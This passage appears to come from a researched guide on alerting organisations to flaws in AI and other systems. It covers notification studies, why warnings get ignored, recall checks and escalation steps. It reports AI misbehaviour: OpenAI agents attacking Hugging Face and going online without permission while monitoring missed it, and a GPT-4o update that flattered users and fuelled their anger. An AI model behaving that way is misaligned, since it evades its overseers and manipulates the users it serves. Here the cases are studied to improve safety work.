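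Intermediaries performed unevenly. In 2016 Stock and colleagues asked hosting companies and national response teams to pass on warnings for some of the sites. Of 20 national teams, 18 responded, but 10 of those opened no reports, and the researchers suspect that these teams forwarded nothing. The five largest hosting companies in the experiment were responsible for 2,082 sites and also opened no reports. One host threatened to sue the university. Others were too harsh with their customers and said they would take sites down unless the owners repaired them quickly.

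Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals, was much more useful. Excluding hosting companies, it accounted for 36 of the 70 reports about sites' own bugs that intermediaries' contacts viewed. The German response team also seemed more willing than others to forward warnings, probably because it already knew the researchers, who worked at a German university.

Despite these failures, sites that the researchers tried to reach through an intermediary were repaired at about the same rate as sites they wrote to directly. For WordPress, the repair rates for all four routes were between 25.1% and 26.5%. It makes sense to write both directly and through an intermediary, and to ask the intermediary to confirm what it has sent and to whom. An academic who wants OntarioMD to warn doctors about AI scribes would do well to find a colleague it already trusts.

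### Short or detailed, and the effect of a legal argument

The evidence mildly favours describing the problem in the first message. Li and colleagues found that more detailed messages led to more repairs, according to the 2017 paper by Stock and colleagues. In that experiment, the least successful email for Git sites was a friendly note in which the researchers said only that they had found a security issue and asked whom to contact. It led to repairs at 20.4% of the sites, compared with 25.8% for a plain email that identified the problem. Slightly more recipients of the friendly note went on to see the full report, but the others had nothing to act on.

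The friendly note went to only 367 Git sites, so part of the gap may be chance. Still, the result is evidence against asking thousands of operators for the right contact before telling them anything. If attackers can't use a flaw, as with Letterlight's missing allergies, the sender can name the product and give the safety step in the first email. For an exploitable flaw, a vague first message may still be justified.

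More detail does not always help. At the end of the 2016 experiment, the researchers emailed full details to the owners they had not yet warned. WordPress sites did worse after this email than those that had received a link to a report. The comparison isn't clean, because the longer email went out at a different time and contained several links, which may have set off spam filters. Plain text with few links is the safest format.

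Small changes of emphasis don't seem to matter. Zeng and colleagues found no detectable difference in effect between messages about the harm to a site's users and messages about the technical fault, or between general and specific subject lines. Translating Google's messages into the recipient's language also made no detectable difference, but Li and colleagues had found that translated messages from an American university did worse than English ones, apparently because recipients took them for spam.

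Adding a legal argument is the only change of wording that may have a large effect. Maass and colleagues randomly assigned site owners one of three messages, sent by a private citizen, a computer-science group or a law group, also chosen at random. The first message explained the harm to visitors' privacy. The second added that the site was breaking the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the third also mentioned fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. They conclude that describing the problem as a breach of law can increase repairs, especially in a letter from the law group. By mistake, every reminder from the law group mentioned the fines, even when the first letter had not, which makes it harder to separate the effect of mentioning fines from that of mentioning the law.

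Senders should be careful about copying this. The researchers left out public bodies because the fines did not apply to them, so the result is little evidence of how a public hospital would respond. Most of the AI Act's duties on operators don't apply yet, and a mistaken legal threat would give the recipient's lawyers an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the alert. But data protection law already applies where a flaw exposes personal data or puts a false diagnosis into a patient's record, and one accurate sentence about it belongs in the alert.

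### Whether to send a reminder

One reminder is probably worthwhile. In 2017, the repair rate for warned Git sites was 7 percentage points higher than for unwarned ones after two weeks, when the first reminder went out, and 11 points higher after four. A second reminder produced no further gain. All the warned sites received both reminders, so some of the later repairs may have come from owners who were slow to act on the first email. Li and colleagues found no benefit from writing to network operators a second time.

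These studies also used long intervals. In 2016, most of the WordPress repairs that the warnings caused came within five days of someone viewing the report, and the researchers recommend intervals shorter than the two weeks they had used. Someone sending an urgent alert should follow up in less than five days, and the poor results of repeated emails suggest doing so by phone.

### Repair rates without a comparison, and the effect of pressure

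Many published repair rates are easy to misread because they have no unwarned group for comparison. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list two campaigns from 2024. In one, about badly configured servers for internet-connected devices, operators repaired 2.25% of 15,046 systems. In the other, about websites that hosted clickbait PDF files, the repair rate was 29.6%. They give no rate for unwarned systems in either case. The first campaign may have achieved almost nothing, and so may the second, if most of the owners who cleaned up their sites would have done so anyway.

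The same problem affects government programmes. CISA sent 2,131 ransomware notices in 2024, but that count doesn't show how many recipients acted or how many attacks would have failed without a warning.

Most owners may fix a flaw whether or not anyone warns them. In 2018, Chrome and Firefox were about to show full-page warnings on sites with security certificates from Symantec, whose checks the browsers' makers no longer trusted. Zeng and colleagues notified 665 affected sites and did not notify another 50. About 88% of each group had replaced their certificates by the end, and the researchers detected no effect from the notices. With only 50 sites in the comparison group, they could have missed a modest effect, but the publicity and the prospect of losing visitors were clearly enough to make most owners act.

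An internet provider can apply pressure more directly. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) examines a provider that quarantined customers' connections until they repaired a flaw. According to a review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 86.6% of quarantined customers made the repair, compared with 75.1% of those who only received an email. The review gives no rate for customers who received no warning. Even so, the rate for email is strikingly high, which suggests that it helps a lot when the warning comes from a company that bills the customers and already has their correct address.

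The developer of a hosted AI model could do something similar by switching off the affected feature for each customer until their administrator confirms reading the warning. This would reach every direct customer who uses the feature. The method suits only features that people can do without for a day.

### How far this carries to AI operators

None of these experiments involved an AI system or measured how AI companies reply to flaw reports. The same is true of the 15 papers that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos selected for their review. Any repair rate for AI operators is therefore a guess based on other fields.

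Their distinction between disclosure and notification shows where the guess is weakest. Disclosure means telling a vendor about a new flaw, while notification means telling the people who run a system about a known flaw that usually has a fix. An alert to AI operators combines the difficulties of both, because the flaw is new and the recipients often can't fix it.

The sites with their own bugs in the 2016 experiment are the closest match, since their owners had no warning from elsewhere and no patch to install. Few owners repaired the bugs unprompted, so the warnings made a large difference, although repairs often took more than a week. Nine of the sites had the same bug from one outside company's code, and all nine became safe on the day the company changed it. A flaw in a model that several AI scribes share could be removed in the same way, which is a good reason to write to the model's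 developer as well as the clinics.

But those website owners could write a repair themselves, while a hospital with Letterlight can only take an interim measure, such as telling doctors to read the original letters. That may be quicker than repairing a website, because it needs no programmer, or slower, because it changes how hundreds of people work. Researchers also can't scan a hospital from outside to see whether its doctors have changed their habits, so the method behind all these figures would not work there.

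The low rates apply best to a sender who emails thousands of clinics without knowing anyone at them. A developer's notice to its own customers is more like Google's messages to site owners who had signed up for them. Account settings blocked about 15% of those messages, and recipients read 61% of the rest, so about half of the intended warnings were read. Someone who phones one hospital and speaks to its chief medical officer avoids most of these losses, but the experiments provide little evidence about what happens next.

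Two smaller findings probably do apply to warnings about AI systems. Nearly a fifth of the German website owners who answered Maass and colleagues' survey hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics. Many clinics may know even less about the model inside their AI scribe, so an alert should use the name that staff see on the screen. Popular websites were less likely than others to fix three of the four encryption problems that Zeng and colleagues studied. The researchers suspect that warnings to large organisations reached the wrong department or were delayed internally, so a sender shouldn't assume that the biggest hospitals will need the fewest reminders.

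Someone with 300 clinics to warn could improve on this evidence while still warning all of them. They could phone 150 clinics chosen at random and email the rest, ask every clinic to reply with the steps it has taken, and phone any that have not replied after two days. Comparing the two groups' replies from before those follow-up calls would show how much difference it makes to phone rather than email a warning about an AI flaw.

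## Why organisations set aside warnings they have read

The email about the Medicare portal and the Objective-See Foundation's bug report were slow to reach the right people. Other warnings reach someone with the authority to act, who reads them and does nothing. The reasons differ, and some are good. A sender who can tell which reason applies has a better chance of changing the outcome.

### A release date that leaves no room

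Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, says the executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

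DT Next carried the full article, in which OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. He does not dispute the emails in any of his quoted remarks.

The employees are anonymous and the newspaper is suing OpenAI, but the reporters saw the messages. It is less clear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI later found other cases in which its models had gone onto the internet without permission and nobody had noticed. The two employees had described this kind of gap in monitoring, so their warning looks right.

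In the reported exchange, the executives talked about the schedule and did not say whether the monitoring was good enough. When recipients respond this way, repeating the evidence achieves little, because nobody has denied it. The sender can instead propose a measure that fits the schedule, such as having two people read the agents' logs every day while the tests continue. They can also ask which executive accepts the risk if the company does nothing, because people may think harder about a risk when they are named as responsible for the decision.

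Well before a launch date, the recipient can decide which findings would delay the launch. A hospital that is about to introduce Letterlight could agree in advance to postpone it if the final tests turn up a missing allergy. OpenAI has since shown that a company can change its launch plans. In September 2026 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then, though, the Hugging Face attack had given its executives much more reason to listen.

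### Anger at the person who found the flaw

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron, known online as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, broke into OpenAI's systems through its help forum. According to their timeline in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they reported the flaw to OpenAI's bounty programme between 8am and 10am UTC. That afternoon they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code, which showed how far an attacker could get. They added this to the report and stopped testing at about 3.30pm. OpenAI confirmed a repair that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report.

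OpenAI's first reaction was still hostile. Dane Stuckey, its security chief, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, DT Next reports. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers. Stuckey later apologised, and on 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. According to Hacktron's staff profile *Harsh Jaiswal*, the two companies now work together to find flaws in OpenAI's systems.

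OpenAI repaired the flaw the same day, and the researchers thanked it for the fast resolution in their own account. The timeline therefore doesn't support The New York Times's grouping of this case with others in which researchers say OpenAI initially disregarded them. The case is better evidence that a recipient can resent the finder and still repair the flaw. Hacktron had indisputable proof, but an offended recipient can more easily dismiss a researcher whose evidence is a failure in 7% of trials.

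Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. The researchers had already filed their report when they made the change through the employee's account, and they could have asked permission first. They might answer that a report without that proof could have sat in a queue. But a finder who has just reported a flaw should normally ask before going further, if only because the next step may be illegal.

An offended recipient writes back about the sender's methods, motives or tone and doesn't mention the flaw. The sender should reply briefly, say exactly what they accessed and when they stopped, and return to the flaw, because a long self-defence keeps the discussion away from it. The recipient can avoid the problem by having an engineer deal with the flaw immediately and a manager raise any complaint about methods later.

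### Good scores on a test that misses the flaw

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong.

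The good results were weak evidence against this flaw. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The user trial recorded whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update, so it used users' approval in both training and evaluating the model.

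A passed test should reassure a recipient only if a flawed model would have been less likely to pass it than a sound one:

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × (chance that a flawed model passes ÷ chance that a sound model passes)

Suppose that, given the testers' unease, there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If a test passes 10% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If the test passes 90% of both flawed and sound models, the chance stays at 30%, however many users took part in the test.

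OpenAI's managers also had a difficult job. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd-seeming models are common in development, that a company may check hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. An executive who hears only that a model feels off has nothing specific to investigate. During the hands-on testing, nobody explicitly flagged the flaw, sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

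A tester who feels that a new model praises bad plans more often than the old one can check by counting. They could write 50 messages in which a user announces a bad plan, send each one to both models, and have colleagues mark which replies praise the plan, without knowing which model wrote them. This might take an afternoon. A recipient who is about to answer a warning with a good test score should first ask whether a model with the reported flaw would have scored any worse.

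OpenAI promised to block future launches when qualitative signals are bad, even if user trials look good. This promise is useful but hard to keep, because someone still has to decide which of many vague complaints justify stopping a release.

### Warnings that never became instructions

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. An emergency system started pumping in more. The operators saw a gauge that showed a high water level, feared that the cooling system was filling up completely, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, which was severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left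 the flow alone, even with the valve open.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A valve stuck open, the gauge rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers later wrote in an internal memo that, at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

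Three people warned that operators might make the same mistake again.

| Who warned | When | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|
| An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator | January 1978 | The NRC did not notify the companies that ran the plants |
| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who asked for clearer instructions to operators | 13 months before the accident | The request "fell between the cracks" |
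| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company | April 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its customers |

This failure was different from OpenAI's. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated Davis-Besse, but their analysis never reached plant operators. The Kemeny Commission found that the senior engineer's warning, "if heeded, could have prevented the accident". That is probably right, but a letter to the plant might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held only one two-hour class a year on problems at other plants.

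This problem is easy to miss because everyone involved seems busy with the warning. The sender can check for it by asking for the exact words that staff received and the date they received them. Drafting those words for the recipient also helps. The Davis-Besse lesson would have fitted into one sentence, such as "Do not cut the emergency cooling because the level gauge is high; check the pressure first." The recipient can refuse to close a case until someone has sent an instruction or signed a reason for not sending one.

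### When most reports are wrong

The recipients in these cases look careless partly because the warnings turned out to be right. People who handle reports every day may find that most are wrong. If 5 reports in 100 are valid and each report takes two hours to check, finding one flaw takes 40 hours on average.

Stenberg (2025), the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 5% of the vulnerability reports the project had received that year described genuine vulnerabilities. About a fifth were "AI slop", which is plausible text from a language model that describes no real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, which adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw. Some members of the security team had only three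 hours a week for curl.

The curl project tried to filter out bad reporters, but it didn't work. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People the project banned could open new accounts the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The reports then improved quickly. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April AI slop was no longer a problem and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, even though nearly all reporters now used AI. But many more reports were arriving. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's figure of more than one a day in May. The table applies the assumed two hours per report to both periods.

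| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | About 2 | At least 7 |
| Share that are real vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of checking a week | 4 | 14 |
| Hours of checking for each real flaw | 40 | 13 |
| Real flaws to repair | One every 10 weeks | One a week |

Each real flaw took much less effort to find, but the curl team had more than three times as much checking to do and about ten times as many repairs to make. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a strain from valid reports that the project had never experienced before. In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) wrote of emergencies, "Then we get to read about it in August," though customers with paid support contracts were exempt from the pause.

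A sender's credentials don't settle whether a report is right. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked for Anthropic, as described earlier. But when an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, the curl team was treating only one as a confirmed vulnerability by the date of Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Reports not confirmed as vulnerabilities may still describe ordinary bugs, so the share of worthless reports is lower than the table implies.

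Curl's figures apply best to large developers with public reporting forms, and few clinics will ever receive seven alerts a week. But too many false alarms can wear down anyone. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

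Overloaded recipients tend to send stock replies and respond slowly to everyone. Reporters can help by making their reports quicker to check, but not by applying more pressure. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a human-written first paragraph that explains the problem and the harm in a few sentences. He also wants a test that the team can run and, if possible, a proposed fix. In his view, reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity, so the word "critical" conveys very little. A sender who calls a moderate flaw moderate may be easier to believe.

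The recipient can save time by first running the sender's own test. Suppose this takes ten minutes per report and rules out 80 of the 95 wrong reports in every 100. The first checks then take about 17 hours and full checks of the remaining 20 reports take 40 hours, or about 11 hours per real flaw instead of 40. If a flaw appears only some of the time, the recipient should run the test as many times as the sender recommends.

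### Flaws outside a bounty programme's scope

OpenAI's bounty rules excluded the forum that Hacktron broke into, because another company, Discourse, hosts it. OpenAI told the researchers that the $6,500 was for the flaw on its own side, not for what they had done to Discourse. Such a rule makes sense because OpenAI can't give strangers permission to attack another company's servers. A defined scope also lets a company direct paid researchers to the systems it most wants tested.

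The exclusion may partly explain the small award. Harsh Jaiswal, who led the work, had earned $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws in their servers. OpenAI has since raised its top payment to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Scope is a poor basis for deciding what to repair, though it is a sensible one for deciding whom to pay. The limits of OpenAI's programme would not have restricted an attacker. Hacktron's route began with a fault in the forum's image software and led, through OpenAI's login system, to employees' ChatGPT accounts. Flaws that involve no attacker, such as the scribes' errors, may also be out of scope.

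If the recipient closes a report as "out of scope", the sender should ask whether anyone has checked if it is true and who is responsible for that part of the system. The sender can also split the report, as Hacktron did when it sent the forum's half to Discourse on the same day. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a repair ready on Monday and published an advisory on Tuesday. A recipient that refuses to pay for a report can still pass it to its engineers or forward it to the right company.

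### When the repair is a risk

An organisation that accepts that a flaw is real may still have reason to delay the repair. A year before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open there, and the plant responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. During the accident the valve stayed open, but the operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut.

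This problem also affects AI models, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. OpenAI thinks several changes in the GPT-4o update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. A hurried repair would have added another change. The company took about 24 hours to return to the earlier version, partly to avoid introducing new faults. While it prepared, it reduced much of the harm by changing the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night.

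The curl team faced a similar choice on 15 September 2026, when it confirmed a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It brought the next release forward by two weeks but no further, for fear that rushing would introduce new mistakes. This was a reasonable compromise because, as Stenberg explains, an attack would need several unlikely conditions and would most probably just crash the program.

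A recipient who is delaying for this reason should be able to say which tests the repair still has to pass and when those tests will finish. If the recipient can't, the sender may achieve more by asking for an interim measure than by arguing about the repair. Worries about retraining Letterlight, for example, are no reason to delay warning the doctors.

### What hindsight does to these stories

Anyone who reads about Davis-Besse today knows what happened at Three Mile Island, and this makes the warnings look more obvious than they did in 1978. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in experiments published in 1975. He gave people short accounts of little-known events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them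 to answer as if they didn't know it.

Famous cases also make the warnings that organisations set aside seem right more often than they are. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are right. Its staff set aside 400, including ten of the right ones. Disaster follows one of those ten, and an inquiry finds the memo. The public now knows of one warning that the organisation set aside, and it was right. But only ten of the 400 were right, or 2.5%.

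These numbers are invented, and we can't get real ones from the famous cases, because nobody investigates the other 390. OpenAI, for example, has described the one time its testers' unease turned out to matter. It would be useful to know how often they felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

Ten missed flaws can do far more harm than 390 wasted checks, so a low rate of mistakes doesn't excuse the mistakes. It does mean people should judge each decision by what the recipient knew and how easily they could have acted. By that standard, Babcock & Wilcox still did badly. Relief valves had stuck open at its customers' plants nine times before the accident, its own engineer had described how the core could be damaged, and a letter to the other plants would have taken little effort. The GPT-4o decision is a closer call because the managers had to weigh vague unease against many good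 results, though a few days' delay to investigate would probably have done little harm. It is hard to judge the OpenAI executives who received the two employees' emails without seeing the full exchange.

An organisation can estimate how often it sets aside correct warnings if it records every warning, the decision and the reason. Once a year, someone who took no part in those decisions can re-examine a random sample of the warnings that staff set aside. If they check 60 and find that none was right, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the warnings it set aside were right. If three were right, it can look up why staff set those three aside and reopen any others dismissed for the same reason.

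## Checking the repair and escalating when nothing happens

A hospital that replies "thank you, we're dealing with it" may have changed nothing. The sender has to find out what the recipient has done, whether it fixed the flaw and, if not, whom to contact next.

Suppose the hospital replies to Calloway's alert about Letterlight, the AI assistant that sometimes leaves a drug allergy out of its summaries. The reply could mean any of four things.

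| Reply | What it should mean | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Received | A person has the alert | Their name, a case number and the time of the next update |
| Understood | The person responsible knows what goes wrong and who is in danger | An explanation of the flaw in their own words |
| Interim measure in place | Staff work differently, or a feature is off | The instruction, the time it went out and a check that staff follow it |
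| Flaw repaired | The product no longer omits allergies, as far as tests can show | The new version number, what the vendor changed, and the number of trials and failures |

Calloway can easily test whether the hospital has understood the problem by asking which old summaries it plans to review. If it plans to review only letters from allergy clinics, it has missed the point about tables and will search the wrong files.

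An interim measure takes more checking, because doctors can ignore an instruction. If the hospital's records software logs who opens each original letter, hospital staff can look up 100 recent prescriptions for patients with an AI summary and check whether doctors opened the letters. If they did so in only 60 cases, the measure is not yet fully in place.

The vendor may also repair Letterlight without telling anyone, and the hospital would then not know to review its old summaries. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) says a sales representative should not remove a recalled drug from a doctor's office without telling the doctor, who may have patients it has harmed.

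### What recall checks offer

An American company that recalls a product is expected to run an effectiveness check, in which it contacts customers to verify that they received, understood and followed the notice. Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, allow visits, phone calls or letters and set five levels of checking. The table applies these levels to a sender who has warned 300 clinics.

| Level | Share of customers to contact | Clinics contacted out of 300 | Clinics that may still not have acted, if all those contacted have |
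|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| B | Over 10% and under 100% | 150, for example | Up to 4 |
| C | 10% | 30 | Up to 27 |
| D | 2% | 6 | Up to 116 |
| E | None | 0 | Unknown |

The last column, which is not part of the rules, is calculated at 95% confidence and assumes that the sender picks clinics at random and gets truthful answers. A sender learns very little about 300 clinics from six calls. Level D makes more sense for a company with 50,000 customers, where 2% means 1,000 calls. A sender with a short list should choose a number of calls and ignore the percentage, and should call everyone if the flaw could seriously injure someone.

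If the checks go badly, the FDA's guidance also advises trying another channel or sending a message that explains the problem and the instructions better. The agency may phone some of the company's customers itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account of the result.

FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2009) includes a model questionnaire. It asks whether the customer received the notice, has any of the product left and intends to return it. It also tells whoever fills it in to check first with colleagues who may have received the notice, which would suit a hospital where one department installed Letterlight and another uses it. But an intention to act is weak evidence. For AI operators, the questions could be:

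1. Who is responsible for the product, and when did the alert reach them?
2. Which version do you run, and how do you access it?
3. What did you tell staff or switch off, and when?
4. How have you checked that the measure works?
5. How many cases have you tested since, and how many failed?
6. How many old outputs have you reviewed, and have you found anyone who was harmed?

Suppose 180 of the 300 clinics say they have acted and the other 120 don't reply. The sender should follow up with all 120 and ask a random 30 of the 180 for evidence. If three of the 30 have none, about 18 of the 180 probably have none, so the other 150 are worth asking too.

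Some recalls can't be checked this way. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* gives the example of a recall that extends to individual users. The developer of a model that anyone can download has the same difficulty, since it has no list of users to sample from.

The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) also distinguishes between completing a recall and terminating it. A recall is "completed" when the company has corrected the products or recovered all it reasonably could. It is "terminated" only when the FDA decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts. Similarly, when a vendor announces that it has repaired an AI flaw, someone outside the company should decide whether the flaw is fixed.

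### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the vendor releases Letterlight 4.2 on 1 February and says that this version no longer omits allergies. The hospital writes 300 new letters about imaginary patients, each with a table and an allergy, and every summary includes the allergy.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves reasonably possible:

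p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 300 clean trials the limit is 0.99%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is now under 1%, down from 7% in Calloway's tests of version 4.1.

A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly three omissions a day in a hospital that receives 300 such letters daily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about public tests of AI models' safeguards, calculating that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a failure 73% of the time.

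The hospital can get a much larger sample with little extra work. It has about 6,000 old letters to review, and once staff have recorded the allergies in them, it can run the same letters through version 4.2. If no summary omits an allergy, the omission rate is probably below 0.05%, or about one every seven working days. Until then, doctors should keep reading allergies in the original letter.

If one of the 300 summaries omits an allergy, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to get it under 1%. It should choose the number of trials in advance. If it repeats the test until a batch has no failures, a product with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of passing within three batches.

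The trials also have to be independent. Running one letter 300 times shows only how Letterlight handles that letter. Running thirty letters ten times each may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support only a claim that the rate is under 10%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on software that detects objects with laser scanners, requires the full number of independent trials for each condition. It also treats that number as a minimum, because a clean result is the most favourable one possible.

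#### Reworded cases

The vendor has seen Calloway's test letter, and its repair may work mainly on letters like hers. If all 300 new letters have a row that reads "Allergies: penicillin", the clean result is weak evidence that the repair works on other kinds of letters. The hospital should include letters that say "came out in hives after amoxicillin", put the allergy below the table or list two allergies. Someone who doesn't know how the repair works should write them.

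Mixing the wordings makes the result less precise for each one. If only 30 of the 300 letters describe the allergy indirectly, the test supports a failure rate under 10% for those letters, even though the overall figure is under 1%. The hospital should also run some letters about patients with no allergies, because a clumsy repair might make the system invent allergies.

#### A filter in front of the flaw

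The vendor may have left the model alone and added a filter that searches each letter for the word "allergy" and restores the line if the summary omits it. If the filter catches 95% of omissions, the visible omission rate falls from 7% to 0.35%, and a test of 300 letters has a 35% chance of showing no failures.

This filter makes the patients much safer. But the model still makes the mistake as often as before, and patients are exposed to it at the old rate again if an administrator switches the filter off or the hospital connects through a route that bypasses it. Another product built on the same model may have no filter. A filter is a poorer defence against attackers, who can keep rewording their input until something gets through.

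Calloway should therefore ask the vendor whether it changed the model, the model's instructions or a filter. If it changed a filter, the vendor can repeat the test with the filter off and share both results. The hospital can then decide whether the filter is good enough, and record that the system's safety depends on it.

#### A new version needs a new test

The clean result applies to version 4.2 with the hospital's settings. A later version, announced or not, may bring the flaw back. The hospital should repeat the full test after each announced update or change of settings.

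A smaller monthly test with the 42 letters Calloway recommended would probably catch an unannounced return to 7%, but it would often miss a return to 1%, so it can't replace the full test.

### When to contact someone else

If the hospital doesn't answer or doesn't act, Calloway has to escalate. The times below run from the first alert and are suggestions, not an established standard. "Urgent" means the flaw could seriously hurt someone any day. The developer should normally have received the first alert too, so the third step means finding somebody more senior there.

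| Step | Urgent | Less urgent | Reason | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second contact at the operator | 1 day | 1 week | The first may be away or may not have recognised the alert | Both names, the channels used and the missed deadline |
| Executive at the operator | 2 days | 2 weeks | Can order an interim measure | The decision requested and the answer |
| Senior contact at the developer | 2 days | 2 weeks | Can repair the flaw and warn every customer | Case number and promised dates |
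| Coordinator | 3 days | 3 weeks | Has contacts and standing that the sender lacks | What it received and whom it will contact |
| Regulator | 4 days | 4 weeks | May be able to demand answers or order action | Reference number and the rule that may apply |
| Other customers | 5 days | 5 weeks | Can protect themselves without the developer | Who received the warning and what it left out |
| Limited publication | 7 days | 6 weeks | Reaches operators that nobody can list | The final text and the time it appeared |
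| Full publication | After the repair, or at a standard deadline | Same | Lets others check the repair and learn from the flaw | Why that date, and any details still withheld |

If a step falls on a weekend, the sender should take it on the Friday before. Calloway sent her alert on Wednesday 13 January, so she would contact the coordinator and the regulator on Friday 15 January, while both offices are open. Limited publication falls on 20 January, the date she gave in the alert.

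Whether she keeps going depends on which of the four replies she gets. "Received" means only that she doesn't need a second contact yet. If the hospital provides evidence of an interim measure and a date for the repair test, she has good reason to pause before the later steps. She should tell her existing contacts before each new step, because a hospital that first hears of her complaint from a regulator will probably stop cooperating.

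The American recall rules reserve public warnings for urgent situations in which other ways of preventing the product's use look inadequate. Even then, the warning can go through the professional press, or only to groups such as doctors and hospitals, rather than to everyone. Calloway could likewise place a short notice in a medical journal's news pages before approaching a newspaper.

Calloway should write each log entry on the day, with a copy of what she sent. For the whole list of operators, the format of an official recall status report, set out in the eCFR, would work with few changes. It covers how many customers the company notified, when and how, how many did and didn't reply, how much product they corrected, what the checks found and when the work should finish. The log lets a coordinator or regulator take over without starting again. It also protects Calloway if the vendor later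 claims that she published without warning.

#### When to skip steps

Some circumstances justify going faster:

- **Someone is being hurt, or attackers already use the flaw.** The sender should contact everyone who can stop the harm on the same day, including the regulator.
- **The details have leaked.** Other customers and the limited notice come next.
- **The recipient refuses in writing.** The sender has nothing to gain by waiting for the next deadline.
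- **Operators can protect people and attackers gain nothing.** Other customers should hear on the first day. Letterlight's flaw is like this, so Calloway should warn any other hospital she knows uses it without waiting five days.

An employee should take legal advice before following this table, because whistleblower laws may not protect a warning to a customer.

### The Airbus A320 alert

In November 2025 Airbus, EASA (the EU's aviation safety agency) and the airlines went through most of these steps in a single weekend. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, an A320, reportedly a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark, had suddenly lost height on 30 October. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries and a diversion to Tampa. Airbus traced the probable weakness to one software version, L104, in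 a computer that helps control the aircraft's nose angle and whose data intense solar radiation could corrupt.

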